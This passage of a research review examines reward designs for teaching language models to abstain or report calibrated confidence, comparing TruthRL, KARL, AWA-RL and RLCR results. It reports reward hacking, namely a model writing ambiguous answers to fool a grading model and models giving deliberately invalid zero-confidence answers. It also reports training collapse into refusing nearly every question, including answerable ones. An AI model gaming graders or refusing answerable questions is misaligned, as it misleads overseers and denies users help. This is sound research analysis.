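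The model trained with TruthRL rarely abstained on mathematics, which it was already good at. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 2.7 per cent of questions and got slightly more right than the original model, whereas the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3 per cent. The gains from TruthRL were smaller for a larger model. Across the four factual tests, it reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers from 28.6 to 21.0 per cent and left correct answers at about 51 per cent.

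Wei and colleagues rank methods by "truthfulness", the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the same as the average ternary reward, so TruthRL was trained directly on the score used to compare the methods, while most of the other methods were not. Even so, the TruthRL models scored below 0 on MuSiQue in all four settings, which is worse than a model would score by refusing every question. Llama, answering from memory, got 8.2 per cent right and 16.0 per cent wrong. It was still attempting questions on which its chance of being correct was well under 50 per cent, the level above which answering earns more reward on average than refusing.

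In a later independent replication, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions to examine where its improvement comes from. They also had each model answer every question before TruthRL training, then withheld its least confident answers until it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL. Their best measure of confidence in this comparison was how far ten additional sampled answers agreed in meaning.

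On average, 84.6 per cent of the answers withheld in this way were wrong. The original model had got 84.3 per cent of the questions TruthRL abstained on wrong, so TruthRL had learned to choose its abstentions about as well as the external check. It still made fewer errors at the same answer rate because reinforcement learning had also taught it to answer more questions correctly. TruthRL also needs only one response per question, while the check needs eleven. Another check, which needs less computation and uses the probabilities of the words in the answer, did much worse, as only 59.5 per cent of the answers it withheld were wrong.

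### Turning the reward for abstention up and down

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied r, the reward for "I don't know". They used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to each question as a fifth option.

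| r | Threshold from the formula | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

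The reward formula explains some of these results. With four real options, a blind guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so at r = −0.5 abstaining is never better than guessing, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, answering earns more than abstaining only on questions the model gets right more than 65 per cent of the time. Granite gets fewer than half the questions right overall, so it would need to identify a subset on which it is that accurate. If it can't, it earns most by abstaining on every question, which it did. Qwen started with higher accuracy and kept answering more than half the questions.

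The results do not fully support Jha and colleagues' conclusion that values of r from about −0.25 to 0.3 consistently reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. At r = −0.25, Granite's wrong answers fell by only 2 points, and Qwen made more errors than it had before training when given the option of "I don't know". Wrong answers fell clearly for Qwen at r = 0.3 and Granite at r = 0, but correct answers also fell, by 17 and 30 points respectively. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

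Other experiments differ on how strongly r affects behaviour. When Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on CRAG, abstentions rose from 15.4 to 24.0 to 33.7 per cent. They recommend r = 0 because it gave the highest truthfulness score, but that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counted as half a correct answer, the model trained with r = 0.5 would score 51.6 on their figures, and the model trained with r = 0 would score 49.2.

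Zhang and colleagues used the same three values, which should move the threshold from 25 to 75 per cent. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points. In the ninth, the model with the highest reward for abstaining answered the most questions, when it should have answered the fewest. They also tested a wider range of values on one model. At r = −1, where abstentions and wrong answers score the same, it answered almost everything. At −0.9 it answered far fewer questions, although under the formula it should still answer whenever it has more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. Raising r further made little difference.

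GRPO may explain the jump, because in a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, it gives an abstention the same advantage for any r above the reward for a wrong answer, whether r is −0.9 or 0.5. *KARL* (2026) reports that these groups dominate what a model learns about abstaining and can push it towards refusing everything.

### Why open-ended questions were harder

Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on Hendrycks Math, a set of competition problems that require the model to produce its own answer. With r = −0.25, correct answers rose from 46 to 66 per cent, but the model never abstained, so wrong answers fell only because it solved more problems.

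Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's samples. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03 per cent of the mathematics problems, even though the prompt invited it to. At that rate, only about 1 in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. On MedMCQA, where "I don't know" was one of the answer options, Granite chose it 6.6 per cent of the time, so about 42 per cent of groups would contain at least one abstention.

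The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on examples of abstaining before reinforcement learning. In one version, they changed a random 30 per cent of the reference answers to "I don't know". In the other, a form of R-Tuning, they made the same change for questions the model had got wrong. The table shows Granite's results on the mathematics problems.

| Training | r | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, out of attempted answers |
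|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66% | 34% | 0% | 34% |
| Random "I don't know" examples first | −0.5 | 35% | 26% | 39% | 43% |
| R-Tuning first | −0.5 | 21% | 34% | 44% | 61% |

The examples solved the sampling problem, since abstentions now appeared often enough for the reward to act on them. But random labels teach a model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when, and the supervised stage also seems to have made the model worse at mathematics. Compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, the one that started with random examples had a total error rate 8 points lower, but its rate of correct answers was 31 points lower. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

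R-Tuning should have done better, because its labels reflected what the model didn't know. Jha and colleagues think it did worse because the model abstained in about 60 per cent of its responses after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this. They suggest limiting abstentions to 20 or 30 per cent of the training examples.

### One attitude to risk for everyone

The main objection to a ternary reward is that r and L are fixed during training, while the harm a mistake does depends on who is asking and why. Someone settling a quiz question may want an answer that is 40 per cent likely to be right, while a nurse checking a dose may not want one that is 90 per cent likely to be right. In theory, a model trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 applies the same 50 per cent threshold to both.

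Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, measured how much this matters. They kept r at 0, trained a separate model for each of several values of L, and scored every model under every penalty for mistakes. On competition mathematics, the model trained with L = 0 got 88.6 per cent of questions right and 11.4 per cent wrong. The L = 1 model got 87.6 per cent right and 6.25 per cent wrong. The L = 10 model got about 63 per cent right and 2.75 per cent wrong, and abstained on most of the rest. If mistakes carry no penalty, the L = 0 model scores best. If each mistake cancels one correct answer, the L = 1 model scores best, with 81 points per 100 questions, against 77 for the L = 0 model and 60 for the L = 10 model. If each mistake cancels ten correct answers, the L = 10 model scores best, with 35 points, and the L = 0 model drops to −25.

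On mathematics, the model trained for a given value of L performed best at that value in only three of the five cases tested. On logic puzzles, the model trained with L = 20 refused to answer anything. Still, no model was best at every value of L in either set of tests, so any single choice of L will suit some users badly.

Pan and colleagues make a different objection, that the 50 per cent threshold stays the same however hard the question is. This is less convincing, because a hard question already has a lower p and so falls below the threshold more often. The threshold should depend on how harmful an error would be. Pan and colleagues' own reward for abstaining varies with the question, but it still favours answering only when p is above 50 per cent.

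A developer could train several models and choose between them, or train one model that reads the required threshold in its prompt, although the threshold had only a weak effect when Mohamadi and colleagues tried this. Zhang and colleagues recommend moving the decision about whether to answer outside the model. They trained models only to answer correctly, then fitted a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right, and withheld answers that scored below a cut-off. The developer can move the cut-off without retraining. At the same answer rates as TruthRL, this method had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. That average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model they tested. On the other two models, the average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's.

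## Why does training sometimes end in a model that refuses everything?

A model that can't tell which of its answers are right may score best by refusing every question, which could explain why Granite did so when "I don't know" earned 0.3. But training can also end in blanket refusal when the reward clearly favours answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a search agent, which looks things up over several steps before answering. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so the model would have scored more on average by answering whenever it had more than a 5 per cent chance of being right. Instead, it refused 99.9 per cent of the test questions and got none right, whereas the same training with no reward for refusing produced a model that got 49.3 per cent right.

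### How a group of eight falls silent

Suppose the model samples eight responses per question under the ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, most attempts at hard questions are wrong. The table shows the advantage that GRPO gives each kind of response as abstentions become more common.

| Eight responses | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstained | – | −0.38 | +2.65 |
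| 4 wrong, 4 abstained | – | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstained | – | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 1 correct, 7 abstained | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 8 abstained | – | – | 0 |

Every group containing both wrong answers and abstentions, but no correct answers, makes abstaining more likely. A correct answer among the abstentions would make answering more likely again, but only if the model samples one. When all eight responses in a group are abstentions, they receive equal rewards, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. This happens in 43 per cent of groups if the model attempts a question 10 per cent of the time, in 92 per cent if it attempts it 1 per cent of the time, and in 99.2 per cent if it attempts it 0.1 per cent of the time.

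GRPO gives an abstention among wrong answers the same advantage however small its reward, which may be why a reward of 0.05 was enough to stop the search agent from answering. Zhang, Fan and colleagues offer another explanation, that refusing is much easier than completing a search. In their experiments, a refusal reward of 0.2 led the model to refuse 92.1 per cent of questions, but only 23.9 per cent when they first improved its searching by fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples from a larger model.

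The habit of refusing spreads because the same parameters produce the answer to every question, and "I don't know" is the same few words whatever the subject. *KARL* trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward on Natural Questions and then tested it on the reasoning tasks in BBH. The model's abstentions there rose from 2.1 to 28.1 per cent, and its correct answers fell from 64.3 to 53.4 per cent.

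The researchers also varied the batch size, the number of questions in each update. Accuracy dropped early in training with batches of 64, 128 or 256 questions. With 64, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

### Why the penalty for drifting doesn't stop it

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this "KL anchor" may fail to stop a model that once answered nearly everything from refusing nearly everything.

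Let P be the probability that the model attempts a question. Training adjusts its log-odds, v = ln(P/(1 − P)), which began at v₀. Let m be the average score for answering and β the weight of the anchor. The push on v is then

P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the anchor. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions and about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. For a model that started by attempting 88 per cent of questions, the anchor's pull is about 0.5β when P has fallen to 50 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the pull is about 0.009β, more than 50 times weaker, although the model has drifted much further.

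The total penalty for refusing everything is also small. For this model the KL divergence would be about 2.1, and β is typically between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.11 points per question. The divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the current one, would grow without limit as P approached zero, but RLHF doesn't normally use it.

### The collapse law

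Che and colleagues prove how fast the collapse happens in a simplified model. Their proof assumes that answering every question would lose points on average, and that the model can choose to abstain during training. It also assumes that the model decides whether to answer from a bounded confidence signal, using the same few parameters for every question. The proof requires some further technical conditions on the course of training, which developers can check in the training logs.

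Under these assumptions, the average reward starts below zero and rises towards it roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. If the model loses 0.1 points per question after 100 steps, it will lose about 0.01 after 1,000. The loss shrinks mainly because the model answers fewer questions, so the rising reward on a chart can be mistaken for progress.

This result depends on the model using the same parameters for every question. If each question had its own parameters, the model would learn to answer the questions above the threshold and refuse the rest. With shared parameters, losses on hard questions also make the model answer easy ones less often. The model can eventually recover, because its few remaining attempts gradually shift towards questions it gets right, but this can take far longer than any normal training run.

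The law describes a simpler algorithm than GRPO. GRPO can make the reward rise faster at first, as 1/t², but it also changes the rule the model learns for when to answer. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the model should answer only when it has more than an 82 per cent chance of being right. Once attempts are so rare that a group of eight contains only one, GRPO scores that attempt +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The effective threshold falls to 50 per cent, and GRPO starts encouraging answers that the penalty was meant to prevent. Che and colleagues checked this on real questions by training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen model. With attempts this rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect on training.

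Some developers discard groups in which every response gets the same reward, and sample new ones. According to the analysis, this doesn't change the expected effect of the reward per sampled response. If the model attempts one question in a thousand, developers need to sample about 125 groups of eight responses to get one group that the model can learn from.

### Ten updates to silence

To test the theory on full models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times and Qwen2.5-7B once on short factual questions. Four-fifths of the training questions were ones the model got right 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90 per cent of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, so answering everything would lose points, but answering only the easy questions would gain them.

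The model had to begin each response with a token for either answering or refusing, which let the researchers directly read its probability of answering. They used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the distortions from that division couldn't cause the collapse.

On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the smaller model's median probability of answering fell from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, an answer earns about 0.73 points on average, so the model would have scored clearly higher by answering.

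In matched runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 100 per cent, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the refusals on the easy ones. They also measured the gradient, the push that training exerts on the parameters. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient was zero and the anchor's was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the matched run, the reward's gradient was 108.

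The larger model refused more often at the start, answering only 51 per cent of the easy questions when it could refuse. It also collapsed within ten updates, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01 per cent for about 6,000 updates. It then recovered, and by update 8,000 the median was back at 100 per cent. The mean was only 65 per cent, however, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. There was only one run at this size, so it is unclear how typical the recovery is.

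### Taking refusal out of training

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. In their experiments each response earned

2 × (outcome) + 1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared difference is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the confidence equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers with low confidence. Since the model never refuses during training, it can't reach a state in which refusals have replaced all the evidence about what it knows.

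With the same training questions, the smaller model would now answer about 80 per cent of questions at the 82 per cent threshold, up from 47 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The larger model ended up answering 98 per cent, with 94 per cent accuracy. A small readout attached to the model's internal state measured the confidence, much like the external classifier that Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommended. The researchers didn't test whether the model could learn to state its confidence in words.

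TruthRL's models ended up refusing many questions but far from all, which needs explaining if collapse is this easy. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on TruthRL's training questions, which came with web pages. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Before training, TruthRL's Llama model got about as many of the benchmark's questions right as wrong, so it was near the borderline where answering everything starts to lose points. Che and colleagues also note that TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so GRPO had no larger penalty to distort, and that a rising reward in a short training run doesn't rule out a collapse in progress.

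The condition doesn't seem to be enough by itself to cause collapse. In *KARL*'s experiments, Llama got 38.7 per cent of the Natural Questions right and 55.3 per cent wrong before training, so answering everything would have lost points at a penalty of 1. Yet after a search over batch sizes, the ternary model still answered 46 per cent of them. It could also phrase its refusals freely, whereas Che and colleagues' models had to choose between two opening tokens. Che and colleagues tested one family of models on short questions, and built the training mixtures to meet the theory's condition. Their experiments therefore show that collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training.

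### Rewarding refusal according to what the model knows

KARL instead keeps refusal in training but changes its reward from question to question, based on an estimate of whether the model knows the answer. It makes this estimate from eight sampled responses. If at least one is correct, a correct response earns 1, and wrong answers and refusals both earn −1. If none is correct, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

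Pan and colleagues use the same information differently in their method, TIAR. They keep the ternary reward and calculate advantages with GRPO as usual, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were correct. Adding this term to the reward instead would also change the advantages of correct and wrong answers. When they tried adding it to the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

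The two methods can push in opposite directions, as the advantage of an abstention shows.

| Eight responses | Ternary reward | KARL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 4 wrong, 3 abstained | +0.54 | −0.38 | +1.14 |
| 4 correct, 1 wrong, 3 abstained | −0.54 | −1.00 | −1.14 |
| 5 wrong, 3 abstained | +1.29 | +1.29 | +2.29 |
| 8 abstained | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KARL discourages abstention if even one response is correct, including when most attempts failed. TIAR strengthens whichever incentive the ternary reward already created, so it makes abstaining more attractive on hard questions. Neither method lets the model learn from a group in which all eight responses abstain.

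KARL's reward therefore still favours abstention in groups without a correct answer, which are common early in training. To deal with this, KARL splits training into two stages. In the first, half the questions use the binary reward, so groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps some abstentions in the samples. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. At all three batch sizes, the model avoided the early collapse and its accuracy rose about as fast as with the binary reward. These are the final results on Natural Questions.

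| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

KARL recovered some of the correct answers that the ternary reward had suppressed, but it also produced more wrong ones. For Llama, correct answers rose by 7.8 points and wrong ones by 5.2, so KARL is better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For Qwen, wrong answers increased more than correct ones. On three other tests, KARL had the higher score for both models when wrong answers were subtracted from correct ones.

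KARL's reward sets a lenient standard by treating a question as known if at least one of eight attempts is correct. A model with a 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly will meet that standard 83 per cent of the time. With only four attempts per question, KARL treated more of the questions the model could answer as unknown, and Llama's correct answers fell to 32.2 per cent.

Both stages are necessary. Without the second, Llama got 50.6 per cent of questions right but 31.4 per cent wrong. If the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back because the samples no longer contained any. Training on questions that Llama already got right about 90 per cent of the time also failed. It then abstained on 0.5 per cent of questions and got 51 per cent wrong.

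The researchers also found a form of reward hacking. When a language model judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as correct or uncertain. To prevent this, they first identified abstentions by their wording. They haven't tested KARL on long answers, and it switches between stages on a fixed schedule.

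The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Pan and colleagues trained each model once, for 20 updates, and tested it on AbstentionBench, which covers questions with no known answer, false premises and missing information. They scored abstention with F1, a measure that falls if a model abstains too rarely or too often. TIAR beat the ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. They claim that TIAR leads in five of six categories, but this relies on one dataset per category and holds only if you combine the results of two models and count ties. Their ternary model didn't collapse either, so the experiment can't show whether TIAR prevents collapse.

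### A refusal reward that reacts to refusals

Zhang, Fan and colleagues repaired their search agent with a method called AWA-RL. A correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The base reward for refusing falls as the question becomes easier for the model:

base reward = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right, with a minimum of 0.05. The developer chooses γ, the "courage" factor, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the base reward for refusing a question is 0.37 when p = 0.1 and 0.04 when p = 0.8. If the estimates are accurate, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the model has more than about a 25 per cent chance of being right. With γ = 1, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

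The second part of the reward depends on how often the model refuses. The average base reward over a batch serves as the expected refusal rate, say 25 per cent. If the model refuses that often, the reward for refusing stays the same. If it refuses 40 per cent of the time, the reward for refusing the question with p = 0.1 drops from 0.37 to 0.10. If it refuses everything, that reward drops to −1, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If it never refuses, the reward rises to 1.

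This penalty has to work before the model refuses everything, because when all the responses to a question are refusals, they all earn −1, so their advantages are zero and the penalty can't change anything. In the experiments it worked in time. With γ = 0.2 and no preparatory fine-tuning, the model got 45.9 per cent of questions right and 29.5 per cent wrong, and refused 24.6 per cent. The next table compares models that had that fine-tuning, using results averaged over three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

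| Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave 4.1 points more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.2, at about the same rate of wrong answers. With γ = 1, it lost roughly as many correct answers for each wrong answer avoided as the fixed rewards did. So the gain over a fixed reward was modest for a model that could already search, and the clearest benefit was preventing the collapse of a model that couldn't search.

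AWA-RL needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate p, and the best γ depends on the model and the data. Its researchers also warn that a model that knows less about minority cultures would learn to refuse questions about them more often. They tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, with searches limited to Wikipedia. Che and colleagues didn't try KARL or AWA-RL on the training mixture that made their own models refuse everything.

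## Can a reward teach a model to say how sure it is?

Che and colleagues avoided collapse by replacing refusals in training with a confidence score, which they measured with a small readout. A model can also write its confidence score next to its answer, where users can read it, and the reward can depend on both the score and whether the answer was right. A suitable reward encourages the model to state calibrated confidence.

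### Paying for an accurate percentage

Let p be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1, and let v be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable reward is

2pv − p²

A right answer earns 2p − p², which reaches 1 at full confidence, and a wrong answer earns −p², which falls to −1. The same reward can be written as

v − (p − v)²

which is the binary correctness reward minus the Brier score. If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected reward is

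2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

Any gap between p and q lowers the average score, so the best report is p = q, which scores q² on average. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, stating 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, stating 0.9 scores −0.27, and stating 0 scores 0.

Because q² rises with q, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 10 to 20 per cent adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in either case.

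The reward is also higher when a model can tell which questions it is likely to get right. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of being right on half the questions and a 10 per cent chance on the rest. If it states 50 per cent every time, it is calibrated and earns an average of 0.25 per question. If it states 90 per cent on the first half and 10 per cent on the rest, it earns 0.41.

### Averaging over every threshold

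In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula from a reward for abstaining. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. Answering has an expected reward of 2q − 1, so it beats abstaining exactly when q is greater than t.

The model never sees t. It states a confidence p, and the program counts the response as an answer if p is at least t and as an abstention otherwise. Now average the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. A share p of the thresholds lies below the stated confidence, and there the response earns 2v − 1. Over the thresholds above it, the abstention rewards add up to p − p². The total is

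p(2v − 1) + (p − p²) = 2pv − p²

With a stated confidence of 0.7, a right answer earns 0.7 + 0.21 = 0.91 and a wrong one −0.7 + 0.21 = −0.49.

The model is therefore trained for every tolerance of error at once, and each user can apply a different cut-off to its stated confidence, which a fixed ternary reward doesn't allow. Wu and colleagues turned to this method after they trained a model with thresholds in its prompt and the thresholds had little effect.

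Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0, where users want an answer however unsure the model is, and near 1, where they want one only if it is nearly certain. Replacing equal weighting in this way produces a cross-entropy reward, which uses logarithms and penalizes extreme overconfidence more sharply than the Brier-based reward. If the thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.99, raising the confidence stated for a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the loss, from 0.50 to 1. Under the Brier-based reward, the loss rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

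### RLCR

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained models with a reward of correctness minus the Brier score, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They prove the two properties derived above, that the reward encourages both accurate confidence and the best available answer.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The model had to reason, answer, analyze what might be wrong, and then state its confidence. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

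They measured confidence in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by stated confidence. AUROC is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model in the earlier example, which always states 50 per cent, has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

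| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 53% / 0.54 | 53.3% / 40% / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 37% / 0.50 | 53.9% / 46% / 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63.0% / 7% / 0.66 | 53.9% / 24% / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 3% / 0.69 | 56.2% / 21% / 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence of 90 to 100 per cent almost every time. It is a weak baseline because it had no training in stating confidence, and the researchers just asked it for a figure after each answer. The classifier is a stronger baseline because it is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. RLCR needs only one model, and it did slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA and clearly better at ranking answers on the other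 tests.

Its calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still 21 percentage points, too high for users to take its stated confidence literally. Averages can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA, where every method reached about 90 per cent accuracy, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated because its constant high confidence happened to match its accuracy.

A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, RLCR matched the accuracy of correctness training, at about 73 per cent, and lowered calibration error from 26 to 10 per cent. On five other tests, calibration error fell from 49 to 25 per cent, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The researchers also tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on the other tests dropped to 43.8 per cent. The model often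 found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8 per cent.

The written analysis reduced calibration error less than the reward did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 per cent. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis, its error fell only from 37 to 34 per cent.

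### When a wrong answer pays better

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score in this reward. The logarithmic score, for example, gives ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the reward is correctness plus this score, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, stated with 50 per cent confidence, earns 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. The model would earn more, 0 + ln 1 = 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

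Damani and colleagues work out when this can happen. Let a right answer earn λ, and let S(p, v) be the penalty for stating p when the outcome is v. If the model reports its confidence accurately, its expected reward changes with q at the rate

λ − [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]

A better answer never earns less as long as the difference in brackets never exceeds λ. For the Brier score the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite λ is large enough. If the score is bounded, some λ will work, but the developer must still choose a large enough one. For example, if the Brier penalty counts double and a correct answer still earns 1, an honest answer with less than a 50 per cent chance of being right has a negative expected reward.

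To test this, the researchers built a game in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier score had an accuracy of 34.4 per cent. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 for RLCR. The researchers concluded that this kind of reward hacking might not happen on many datasets.

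Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that it does happen on some real datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several, including their own version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The table shows accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | DeepMath-103K |
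|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

With the double Brier penalty, the model's correct answers fell by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, in which giving up earns more reward than answering only when the chance of being right is low. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, so the model had learned to abstain without any explicit reward for it. On an easier mathematics set, the double penalty had almost no effect on accuracy.

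Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward made by averaging an abstention reward over thresholds never favours a worse answer, under mild conditions on how the developer weights the thresholds. Wu and colleagues' derivation is therefore a general way to build rewards that are safe in this sense, including RLCR's.

### A small model trained on mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Two versions stated a single confidence in the whole answer, one trained with the Brier-based reward and one with the cross-entropy reward. Two more stated a confidence in each step of the solution, and the program either multiplied these confidences or took the lowest.

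In another version, Wu and colleagues used the critic's final prediction as the confidence, instead of having the model state it. The critic is a second network that the training algorithm PPO uses to predict how much reward a response will earn. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction estimates the chance of being right, and training the critic minimises the squared error of that estimate, which is the Brier score.

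The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Each model has one ratio of right to wrong answers when it answers everything and another averaged over all thresholds. The "gain" is the logarithm of the improvement from the first ratio to the second. An answer stated at 80 per cent confidence counts at 80 per cent of thresholds, so the average weights each answer by its confidence. A model that always states 100 per cent confidence has a gain of zero. The last column below gives both ratios, calculated from the published accuracy and gain.

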